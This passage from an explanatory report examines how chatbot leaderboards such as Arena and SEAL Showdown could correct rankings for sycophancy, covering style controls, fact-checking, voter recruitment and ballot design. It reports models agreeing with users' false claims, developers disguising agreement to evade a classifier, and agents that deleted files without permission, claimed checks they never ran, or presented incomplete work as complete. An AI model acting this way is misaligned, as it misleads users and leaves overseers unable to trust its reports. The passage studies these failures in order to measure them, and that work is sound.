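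Other features are less clear-cut. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Its users preferred answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought. Controlling for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra computation improved its answers, that correction removed some of the quality the leaderboard was supposed to measure.

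*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined whether controlling for style brings a ranking closer to competence, using 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. On the live site in July 2026, switching style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. The paper compared three versions of the ranking with tests that don't use votes. The table gives the rank correlation for each, where 1 would mean an identical order.

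| Test | Models compared | No control | Formatting controlled | Formatting, length and language controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (many subjects) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

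Controlling for formatting slightly lowered the correlations on all seven tests in the study, including the five here, whereas it should have raised them if style had been hiding competence. Each difference was small enough to be chance, and the tests did not include GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models that had moved furthest. The corrected ranking may still be fairer, but this study gives no evidence that it is more accurate. One likely reason the correlations did not rise is that better models also organise their answers better. In the French data, models that used more formatting tended to have higher scores (correlation 0.60), and part of that link remained after the correction (0.46).

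The weights also vary between groups of voters. For *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, and people then voted on the chatbots in two rounds. The weight on lists was 0.294 in the first round, about nine times Arena's 2024 figure. The weight on bold text fell from 0.223 in the first round to −0.007 in the second. The rounds had only about 800 and 1,100 votes, so these estimates are imprecise, but an operator still shouldn't copy another leaderboard's weights.

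### Controlling for tone

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended Arena's method to tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was told to sort each model's side of a conversation into one of five tones and to ignore what the user had written. Arena added the tones and a count of emojis to the regression.

| Tone | Win rate against a neutral answer | Weight with style also controlled |
|---|---|---|
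| Very positive | 63.7% | +0.029 |
| Positive | 58.6% | +0.015 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 |
| Negative | 36.1% | −0.043 |
| Very negative | 54.0% | −0.003 |

A 63.7% win rate would be a lead of 98 points, yet the weights look tiny beside the 0.238 for length in the same regression. The win rates and weights are on different scales, because a weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation change. For a tone that few answers have, that change is much smaller than the step from neutral to very positive. The win rates also aren't adjusted for which models gave the cheerful answers. If newer models were both friendlier and better, very positive answers would win often even if nobody cared about tone. Emojis had a weight of almost zero (−0.004), so they seem to have added nothing once tone was included.

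With the new terms, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7, which has a more subdued style, rose. Arena cautioned that the analysis was observational and that a positive tone might accompany better answers for reasons it had not measured.

Tone is also a poor stand-in for sycophancy. In Arena's example of a very negative answer, a user asks when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The model replies that this never happened, that nobody can transport a country, and that the question is nonsense. It is right to reject the premise, though it does so a little brusquely. Tone control makes up for any votes the model lost by being brusque, but it would do the same for a brusque answer that was wrong.

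### An agreement control

An operator could put agreement itself into the equation. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's claim and 0 if it doesn't, and let "style" stand for the four terms above. The simplest agreement control is

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + style + δ × (g_A − g_B)

If δ is positive, voters lean towards the answer that agrees, and ranking the models by s removes that advantage.

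Statistics can remove the effect only if agreement is measured well. Liu (2026) included a "sycophancy score" among 11 simple text features in an analysis of 98,000 Arena battles and found that it did not predict the winner (p = 0.72). Yet in the battles that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time when the two answers differed in agreeableness. Liu's features describe only the surface of the text, so they can't be used to tell whether an answer accepts the user's claim. Adding this score to the Bradley-Terry model would barely change the results, but a leaderboard operator might then wrongly claim that the ranking was free of sycophancy.

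#### Agreeing with a true claim

Adjusting the scores for agreement would correct too much even if agreement were measured perfectly. Suppose two models meet only on prompts where the user is right, and one always agrees with the user while the other always disagrees. The agreeing model wins 70% of the battles, which gives it a lead of 147 points. That whole lead is deserved, because the agreeing model is always right.

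If voters reward agreement with true claims at the same rate in other battles, the regression will set δ at 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% win rate. The control then subtracts 147 points and puts the two models level, although one is always right and the other is never right. With the 59% rate from Arena's mix of true and false claims, δ would be 0.36, and the control would subtract 63 points, leaving the accurate model 84 points ahead.

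The validity label solves this. Let F be 1 if the user's claim is false and 0 if it is true:

log-odds that A beats B = s_A − s_B + style + δ × F × (g_A − g_B)

On true claims the last term is zero, so the contrarian stays 147 points behind. The operator has to decide how to treat claims that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use seven labels, including "partially valid", "unsupported" and "religious or value-based", and the operator has to choose a value of F for each.

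The new term can remove a reward for false agreement, but it can't add a penalty. In the earlier example, one model affirmed all 100 claims, 20 of them false, and its rival was always right. The first model led by 14 points because 60% of voters chose its answer when the claim was false. Both models agreed with the 80 true claims and split those votes evenly, so the regression gives them equal strength and attributes the first model's extra votes on the false claims to δ. This removes the 14-point lead, but it leaves the two models with equal scores even though the first is wrong on a fifth of the prompts.

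The control can do harm by removing a lead that a model gained by being accurate. If 60% of voters had preferred the correction, the accurate model would have led by 14 points, but the regression would have made δ negative and the control would have removed that lead. An operator should therefore use the control only if an audit has found that voters favour false agreement.

Arena voters slightly favor answers that wrongly agree with the user. These answers win 55% of the time, which puts the effect, δ, at about 0.20 in log-odds, or 35 rating points, give or take 14. Battles with such an answer are rare, so correcting for the effect would change the gap between the most and least sycophantic models by only about 2 points over all prompts. The correction could matter more in a separate ranking for personal advice.

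#### A model that always agrees

Suppose one model agrees with the user in every battle against a rival that never does, and it wins 60% of those battles, which is a lead of 70 points. The agreeable model may be 70 points stronger, with voters indifferent to agreement. The two may be equally strong, with agreement worth 70 points. Or the agreeable model may be weaker, with agreement worth more than 70 points. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes between these two models would not show which one is right.

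The information has to come from other pairs of models. Suppose the agreeable model is also compared with a third model that agrees with users about half the time. The agreeable model wins 50% of the battles in which both models agree with the user and 55% of those in which only it agrees. The difference suggests that agreement is worth 35 points. Subtracting these from the original lead of 70 leaves 35 points for strength.

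This works only because the third model's behaviour varies. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static features, which stay the same for a competitor in every comparison, from dynamic ones, which change between comparisons, such as playing at home. Dynamic features help a statistical model to tell a competitor's merit from its circumstances. If every model had a fixed level of agreeableness a, the equation for any pair would be

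s_A − s_B + δ × (a_A − a_B) = (s_A + δa_A) − (s_B + δa_B)

The right-hand side is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose strengths already include agreeableness. Any value of δ would fit the votes equally well if the strengths changed to match. The control therefore depends on models that agree in some battles and not in others.

Borrowing also assumes that voters reward agreement equally in every pair, which may not be true. In Liu's data, the weight on word count fell from 0.58 to 0.14 in battles between closely matched models. The regression behind the larger figure did not include the models' strengths, so part of that figure probably reflects better models writing more. If the weight on agreement falls in the same way, a correction learned from unequal opponents would subtract too much from the scores of closely matched models.

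The correction could also be too small. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, studied 1.8 million Arena votes and found that people judge closely related models more decisively than their scores predict. Llama 3 70B beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 64.7% of their decided battles, although their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted. When two answers are mostly alike, their few differences may count for more. If agreement with the user is one of those differences, a correction estimated from unrelated models would be too small for two versions of one model, which is the comparison a developer makes before a release.

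The validity label doesn't solve this problem, because on false claims the always-agreeing model still agrees every time and its rival never does. The only baseline in the pair's own battles is the true claims, where the agreeable model wins because it is right. If it won 70% of battles on true claims and 55% on false ones, the drop would make δ negative (−0.65), as if voters disliked false agreement, although most of them chose it. An operator could reduce this error by estimating separate weights for true and false claims and then adding the reward for true agreement back into the scores, but the separate weights would still have to come from other pairs.

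#### Tone the user wanted

The agreement term may also remove credit for helpful sympathy. A person who has just lost a job and blames an unfair manager may be wrong about the manager and still be better served by a sympathetic answer than by a cold one. AI graders often mislabel sympathy as agreement, so a control that relies on them would count some kindness as sycophancy and subtract its effect from the scores.

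The validity label can't prevent this because it describes only the claim, not what the person needed. When the claim is false, the sympathetic answer may also be the one that fails to correct it, and the votes don't show whether people chose it for its sympathy or for not correcting the claim.

In Arena's data on tone, very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which Arena attributes to people who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. A model that mocks these people thoroughly is doing what they asked, but controlling for tone treats part of its success as a matter of style.

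Measuring how much tone affects the scores would take an experiment with edited answers. In 2024, LMSYS planned randomised trials for length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending such trials two years later.

#### The same difficulty with refusals

LMSYS suggested that the style terms could also include words associated with refusal. That would protect models that lose votes for declining harmful requests, which account for much of Arena's refusal penalty, but it would equally protect models that decline harmless ones. To distinguish the two, the operator would need a label for whether each refusal was warranted.

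### Adding a penalty for errors

In July 2026 Arena introduced a different kind of correction that measures errors directly. Arena defends voters' taste for good style, since communicating well is part of a chatbot's job, but it worries more that a polished answer can hide mistakes.

The factuality ranking begins with a random sample of battles. A program extracts the claims in each answer that someone could verify on the web, and AI agents search for evidence and estimate the probability that each is true. If t is the average probability for an answer's claims, the battle gets a second result between 0 and 1:

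factual result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/τ))

Arena chooses the constant τ so that these results vary about as much as the human votes do. It then fits the strengths to both sets of results, weighting the votes 75% and the facts 25%.

This can do what the agreement control can't. In the example with 20 false claims, the accurate model won 48% of the votes. Suppose the fact-check gives it a clear win on those 20 prompts and a tie on the other 80, for a win rate of 60% with ties counted as half. The combined win rate is about 0.75 × 48% + 0.25 × 60%, or 51%, which moves the accurate model from 14 rating points behind to 7 ahead.

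Arena has checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and found that 87% were true. Scores for factuality and preference had only a weak positive correlation. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as factuality was given more weight. Some of this drop is to be expected, because models chosen for standing out on one measure usually stand out less on another. OpenAI's and xAI's models held steady or gained, while Anthropic's and Google's held steady or lost.

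The fact-check covers only part of sycophancy. It skips opinions, so it can't detect a model that takes the user's side in a quarrel. This matters because Arena's voters leaned most towards answers that agreed with the user when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. The fact-check could also miss an answer that relies on a false belief without stating it. For example, someone who asks how to time their leftover antibiotics for a cold might get a sensible timetable with no false statements.

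Arena's factual comparison is also lenient towards non-committal answers. If only one answer makes checkable claims and they are mostly true, Arena records a factual tie. If they are false, the answer that made no claims wins. This is fair to an honest "I don't know", but a long answer made up of generalities can't lose the factual part of a battle either. Arena relies on human voters to penalize empty answers, and it is unclear whether they do so when those answers are long and friendly.

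Visitors see this ranking only if they select it from the "Corrections" menu, as Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains. They can't change the 25% weight.

### Developers will train against a published classifier

*The Leaderboard Illusion* opens with the economist Charles Goodhart's remark that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. An agreement classifier could easily fail in this way if it were used to adjust the scores. When Arena introduced its tone control, it published the full instructions it had given Gemini for classifying tone. Any developer could run the same classifier on its own model's answers and adjust the model until they counted as neutral.

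Controlling for sycophancy gives models an advantage for disguising their agreement, which gains them nothing in uncontrolled scores. Suppose false agreement adds 35 points in battles where only one answer has it, and the control subtracts 35 points when the classifier detects it. An answer that pleases the voter in the same way but escapes the classifier keeps the 35 points. It might add a token objection ("Some would disagree, but your reasoning is sound") or simply help with the voter's plan. The scale used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has steps for implicit validation and omission, which should catch the simplest versions, but a developer with a copy of the classifier could keep searching for wording that it misses.

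Developers can also switch to optimizing features that nobody controls for. In the French votes, varied vocabulary was associated with about 17% higher odds of winning per standard deviation, compared with 11% for bold text. Arena's four style features don't include vocabulary. Using more varied words is harmless, but it may not make a model more helpful.

*RSI Arena* shows what can happen when an optimiser receives the votes. After the first round, Huang and colleagues gave each AI agent the battles its chatbot had played and three more days to train it. The median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against a reference model from NVIDIA shrank from 207 points to 35, even with style control. Answers of 61 tokens, perhaps three sentences, had probably been too short to be useful, so much of the gain may be real improvement. The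 style terms also may not have captured the full effect of such a large change in length. The scores don't show how much each contributed. Across all ten chatbots, gains in votes had no clear relation to gains on standard tests.

An operator could keep the classifier secret, but then nobody outside could check the correction. Leaderboards already differ in how much they disclose. Scale AI promises not to give outsiders the votes behind its ranking. Arena publishes its ranking code and a fraction of its data so that others can audit the results, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. As a compromise, the operator could publish the definition of agreement and the classifier's error rates immediately, keep its exact instructions private for a few months, and release them with the graded battles when a new version replaces it. An outside auditor could have access to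 the current version throughout.

### What to publish with a corrected score

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the original and corrected rankings side by side and stating what the correction removes. *RSI Arena* shows why this is useful. In the first round, NVIDIA's reference model scored 1182 and the best of the agents' chatbots scored 1161. With style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, the scores were 1095 and 1094. Readers who see both results learn that people preferred NVIDIA's model and that length and formatting could account for the preference.

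For agreement, an operator should publish each model's score with no control, with style control, and with both style and agreement control, all from the same battles. The operator should report the weight δ with a confidence interval and calculate it separately for closely matched models and for unequal ones, since a large difference between the two values would mean that a single correction doesn't fit both groups. The operator should also mark the models whose agreement hardly varies, because their corrections come almost entirely from other models' battles.

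One of these rankings has to be the default, and most visitors will look only at that one. The operator should choose the default, and the date of any change to it, before seeing which models would gain.

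## Would different voters, prompts or ballots work better?

Statistical corrections work with the votes already collected. A leaderboard operator can instead recruit different voters, ask them a different question or choose some of the prompts. It can also overrule votes it considers harmful, or record how models behave without collecting preferences. Leaderboard companies and researchers have tried most of these approaches in some form, though usually for reasons other than sycophancy.

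### Recruiting the voters

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its voters may differ from the people who rely on the ranking. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, recruited more than 20,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for its own leaderboard, *HUMAINE*, aiming for about 1,000 in each of 22 groups based on age, ethnicity or politics. Participants chose topics from their own lives and talked to two anonymous models for at least three turns before judging them. Prolific then weighted the groups to match census data.

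Longer conversations help detect sycophancy because a user can object to an answer and see whether the model gives in. Most of Arena's early conversations were too short for that.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 97% probability of being the best of the 27 models overall. Age groups disagreed more than ethnic or political groups did, but not enough to change the top of the ranking much. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also come first on Arena, and Findeis and colleagues found that it complimented users far more than GPT-4o did. It may well have won on ability, but any dislike the panel had for the compliments wasn't strong enough to put another model first.

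Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, draws its voters from verified users of the company's chat service, with one account each. While they are chatting, the service occasionally offers to show them the current model's next answer beside one from a rival model, and they can decline before seeing either. No small group dominates, since 95% of battles come from people with fewer than 20. About 89% of the voters have a degree, and 57% have an advanced or professional one.

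These voters still like long answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The voters also ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first before any correction for style, but it fell to fourth when Scale controlled for length alone.

Verifying or recruiting voters therefore protects a leaderboard against duplicate accounts and an unrepresentative crowd, but it doesn't make people check facts. Neither company designed its leaderboard to test for false agreement, so their results can't show whether their voters reward it less than Arena's voters do.

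Recruitment also limits the number of votes. *HUMAINE* has 21,352 judgements, or about 61 for each of the 351 possible pairs of models, while Arena has more than 82 million votes. If wrong agreement were as common in Prolific's conversations as in Arena's, an audit of all 21,352 judgements could detect a 55% preference for the wrongly agreeing answer, but not a 52% preference, which would take about 98,000 battles.

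Some evidence suggests that volunteers and recruited annotators prefer different answers. Movva and colleagues found that preferences on Arena and Reddit, where people take part by choice, were often the opposite of those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, which used recruited annotators. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's participants strongly disliked it. The cause could be the people or the setting, since someone paid to judge answers may take the task more seriously than someone trying out a new chatbot for fun.

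An operator could also look for voters who know the subject. In November 2025 Arena added expert and occupational categories, which rank models on difficult problems from real work. These categories select prompts, not voters, and someone who asks a specialist's question may not be able to judge the answer. A lawyer might spot a wrong citation at once, or might miss it because the question was about an unfamiliar area of law.

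Paying experts to check answers would be more reliable but slow. Detecting a 55% preference requires 780 decided votes. At four minutes a battle, about the pace of the graduate students who worked for Chiang and colleagues, those votes would take 52 hours, not counting time for ties or second opinions.

### Asking a different question

A single vote mixes accuracy with manner, so one remedy is to ask about them separately. *HUMAINE* asks participants to compare two models on task performance and reasoning, how well they adapted to the conversation, communication style, and "trust, ethics and safety". Participants then choose an overall winner.

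People readily chose an overall winner but often called trust a tie. Prolific allows for this with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that includes ties. If η measures model A's advantage over model B and ν is how readily people call a tie on that question, then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

For two equal models, η is zero and the share of ties is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.5 means 20% of comparisons are ties, and a ν of 2 means half are. Detecting a 55% preference among decided votes would then take about 975 comparisons with 20% ties and 1,560 with 50% ties.

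The ties might mean that the models were equally trustworthy, or that the conversations gave people little basis for judging trust, as when someone asked for a packing list. xAI's Grok-3 led slightly on this question, but Prolific advises caution because the results were so noisy.

Asking voters about each quality separately helps only if they can tell the qualities apart. In the study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, agreement also made people trust a model's competence more, so a vote on trust could reward sycophancy just as an overall vote does. The experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues are more encouraging, since people found a supportive system more understanding but no better at practical advice.

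An operator could also replace "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer is more accurate?" Take the earlier example in which the right answer wins 60% of the vote, because a third of voters notice the error and most of the others prefer how the wrong answer sounds. If the new question stopped the others from favouring the better-sounding answer, the right one would win 67%. If it led half of all voters to notice the error but didn't change the preferences of the rest, the right answer would win 70%. Voters who can't recognise the error will still be guessing under any wording.

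#### The Community Alignment comparison

Community Alignment offers the best evidence that the set-up of a vote changes how much people reward agreement. Its annotators barely favoured the more agreeable answer, whereas Arena's voters clearly did. The instructions might explain the difference, because the annotators were taking part in a project about values, not just picking a favourite chatbot.

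But the datasets differ in much more than their instructions.

| | Arena | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors who choose to take part | Recruited crowdworkers | Annotators in five countries |
| Conversations | Any subject | Values, controversies or any subject | Guided by values |
| Answers | Two, usually from different models | Up to four at first, from a pool of 21 models | Four from one model |

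Movva and colleagues point out that Community Alignment and PRISM both told people to start conversations guided by their values. The datasets still measure different preferences. PRISM's answers came from many models and often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment told one model to write four answers expressing diverse values, so the answers had a similar style and differed mainly in content, such as whether they suggested a luxury or a budget option.

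A vote can show a preference for a trait only if the two answers differ in that trait. In nearly 70% of Community Alignment's pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Taking both answers from one model removes most differences in ability. On Arena, where the answers come from different models, the more agreeable answer may sometimes win because a better model wrote it.

Community Alignment's annotators were nearly neutral about agreement, but they had a 12-percentage-point preference for responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism. The near-neutral result therefore doesn't show that the project's way of asking removes the wish to hear good news.

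To test how the ballot's wording affects votes, an operator could show everyone the same prompts and answers and randomly vary the question. Telling a 55% preference for false agreement from no preference would take about 1,560 decided votes for each wording. That is a small experiment for a leaderboard with millions of visitors, and the operator could run it without changing its main ranking.

### Choosing the prompts

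The order of two models can depend on what people ask. On Showdown, Claude models with extended thinking, which work through a problem before answering, did better on difficult prompts than the same models without it, but had little advantage on easier ones. Scale AI found that difficult prompts were too rare to affect the ranking. Reasoning tasks made up only 4% of the prompts and coding 12%. Before style correction, Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place with its thinking version.

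Suppose a thinking model beats its faster sibling 60% of the time on hard prompts and loses narrowly on the rest, winning 48%. Its overall win rate is

0.60 × h + 0.48 × (1 − h)

where h is the share of hard prompts. If a tenth of prompts are hard, it wins 49.2% and ranks second. It draws level when the share reaches one in six, and at 30% it wins 51.6%. Neither model has changed, and neither have the voters' tastes.

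An operator can choose a target mix of prompts and reweight the battles to match it. Each battle's weight is the target share of its kind of prompt divided by the actual share. If questions with checkable answers make up 10% of battles and the operator wants 30%, each of those battles counts three times and each of the others about 0.78 times. Reweighting makes the results less precise. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 10,000 battles would then carry about as much information as 6,900 unweighted ones.

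Somebody also has to choose the target mix of prompts. In one week, 17.5% of the tasks on Arena's agent service were writing code and another 8.9% were debugging it, together twice Showdown's share of coding. Each mix may be right for the people who use that particular service. Publishing a ranking for each kind of prompt lets readers use the one closest to their own work, provided each ranking has enough votes.

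The mix of prompts can change what people appear to like. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability did 34 points worse, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the conversations, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The same people might have rewarded it in answers to prompts about home insulation or electric cars. A dislike of hedging or pushback measured on one set of prompts could also be specific to those prompts.

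#### Prompts with a known answer

Reserving a fixed share of prompts for questions with known answers or false premises to counter sycophancy can backfire if people simply vote on the answers. For example, two models might be equal except that one agrees with a false claim and the other corrects it, with the agreeing answer winning 55% of the time. The agreeing model would then lead by about 2 rating points if such prompts made up 5% of battles, and by about 7 if they made up 20%.

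The operator should therefore grade the planted prompts against the known answers and report the results in a separate column. A test with false premises could count how often a model corrects them, and a test of factual questions could penalise wrong answers more than "I don't know". BullshitBench is similar to the false-premise test. It uses an AI judge to decide whether a model rejected the premise, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards* (2026).

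Such a column doesn't need many questions to be useful. Even 100 independent questions would give each model a margin of error of no more than about 10 points, which is small compared with the differences between models on BullshitBench. Upkeep would take more work, because the operator has to keep replacing questions that may have leaked into training data.

It also has to choose the judge carefully. Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. This bias could distort a comparison between developers, although it should matter less when the judge only has to decide whether an answer rejected a false premise.

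### Overruling the votes

An operator that thinks people voted for the wrong answer could reverse the votes. Movva and colleagues tried this with Arena battles in which one model refused a harmful request and lost to a model that complied. They ranked the pairs by how strongly this pattern appeared and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them.

They then trained a small reward model once on the original votes and once on the altered ones. A reward model predicts which answers people prefer and can be used to train a chatbot. On the safety questions of the RewardBench 2 test, the model trained on the original votes picked the right answer 8.9% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so training on Arena's votes had made it prefer unsafe answers. The model trained on the votes with 1,000 reversed scored 46.2%. The paper's abstract gives this gain as 37%, meaning percentage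 points. Results for mathematics, following instructions and other skills stayed within the original margin of error.

The team also recalculated Arena's scores with reversed votes. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed Gemini 1.5 Pro after gaining 112 points, enough to turn an even match into a 66% win rate. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

This is a sensible repair for training, because a developer decides how its chatbot should behave and need not copy every preference in the data. But a leaderboard that claims to show what people prefer no longer measures preference if its operator overrides votes. The person who asked for toxic material did like the answer that supplied it, so reversing the vote records a choice that nobody made. The size of the resulting shifts shows how much of the ranking would then depend on the operator's judgement.

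Reversing votes for the wrong answer also shifts scores much more than removing the disputed battles does. Suppose an honest model faces an equally strong rival, and in one battle in twenty only the rival wrongly agrees with the user. If the rival wins 55% of those battles, the honest model trails by about 2 points. Removing those battles puts the two models level, while reversing every vote for the wrong answer puts the honest model 17 points ahead.

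Reversing votes might be a fair way to reward honesty, but it depends heavily on the grader. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used tended to flag answers for wrongly agreeing with the user when people did not, so an operator relying on it would sometimes take a win away from an answer that deserved it. An operator that reverses votes should publish the result under another name, such as "safety-adjusted score", alongside the original ranking.

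### Recording what models do

Arena has also started to rank models by their conduct. Its Alignment Index, introduced on 8 October 2026, compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which they worked as agents on people's real tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations scored higher than older ones. Even the best models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

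A vote can miss an agent's false claim to have checked something, because the user gets a reassuring report and has good reason to approve unless the work visibly breaks. An observer who can see the agent's actions can compare them with the report.

However, the index covers agents at work, while much of the concern about sycophancy is about conversation. It counts failures such as deleting files or making false reports about the agent's own work, so it would miss a chatbot telling someone that their antibiotics will cure a cold. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model will correct its users.

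Arena's agent data contain signs of sycophancy. In a June report on its agent leaderboard, Arena (2026) observed that agents sometimes push back but usually only sound firm, then give way under further pressure. Arena calls this "bluster". It uses "bluffing" for a rarer problem, in which an agent presents incomplete work as complete. Neither was among the five signals in the leaderboard's score at the time.

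Comparing models' conduct fairly requires giving them similar tasks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling of results in 1.8% of coding sessions, but warns against comparing models because each worked on a different, non-random set of tasks. Arena's agent leaderboard avoids this problem by assigning a model to each session at random.

Rare failures still take many sessions to measure. The index averages about 3,300 sessions per model. If severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of them, each model would have about 60 cases, and its estimated rate would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The index could distinguish a model that oversells in 1% of sessions from one that does so in 3%, but it could not reliably distinguish rates of 1.6% and 2%.

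### One score or several columns

An operator that has votes, fact-checks and records of conduct can combine them into one score or publish them side by side. A combined score requires a weight for each measure. Suppose model A leads model B by 30 points on votes and trails by 60 on factual accuracy. In a simple weighted average of the two, A leads by 7.5 points if accuracy counts for 25%, and B leads by 6 if it counts for 40%. The models tie when accuracy counts for one third, and the operator can't determine from the votes whether its weight should be higher or lower than that.

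Arena's factuality ranking gives accuracy 25% of the weight. Arena says this is enough to keep inaccurate models from scoring high while respecting what people prefer. It also warns that its fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not always match what is most useful. This warning is a good reason not to give accuracy all the weight, but it would justify 20% or 35% just as well.

Averaging separate scores can also reintroduce a preference for deferential answers. The June version of Arena's agent leaderboard scored five signals separately and then averaged them.

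| Signal | What counts in the model's favour | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user marks the task as successful | User |
| Praise or complaint | Praise outnumbers complaints | User |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's response to a correction | User |
| Bash recovery | The agent quickly recovers from a failed command | Computer |
| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't call tools that don't exist | Computer |

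Three of the five signals depend on whether the user was satisfied. If a user wrongly "corrects" sound work and the agent obeys, the user may accept the result, and the agent gets credit for steerability. An agent that explained why the original was right could lose that credit. If the signals were shown in separate columns, readers could at least see that a model owed its place to approval. Arena updated the signals in November. Its *Coding Index* (2026) now appears in a menu that lists alignment, coding, steering and tool use separately, alongside an overall ranking.

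The case for a single score is stronger if models that do well on one kind of alignment test also tend to do well on others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 37 behaviours in 904 scenarios and found this tendency, with one general factor explaining a substantial part of the differences between models. But a model can still have a particular weakness, and someone choosing a medical chatbot needs to know about it. *Alignment Leaderboard*, which also covers 37 behaviours, including sycophancy and admitting uncertainty, addresses this by listing each model's weak spot beside its score.

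Columns have their own drawbacks. Each needs enough data to be reliable, and developers can advertise whichever one makes their model look best. If two models are equal on five independent columns, there is a 23% chance that at least one column will show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Many readers will also look only at the column the site shows first.

It is still better to report sycophancy in a separate column, because models differ greatly in how often they wrongly agree, and a ranking by votes would hide nearly all of that difference. One column may not be enough, since the same models can be the most sycophantic on one test and the least sycophantic on another.
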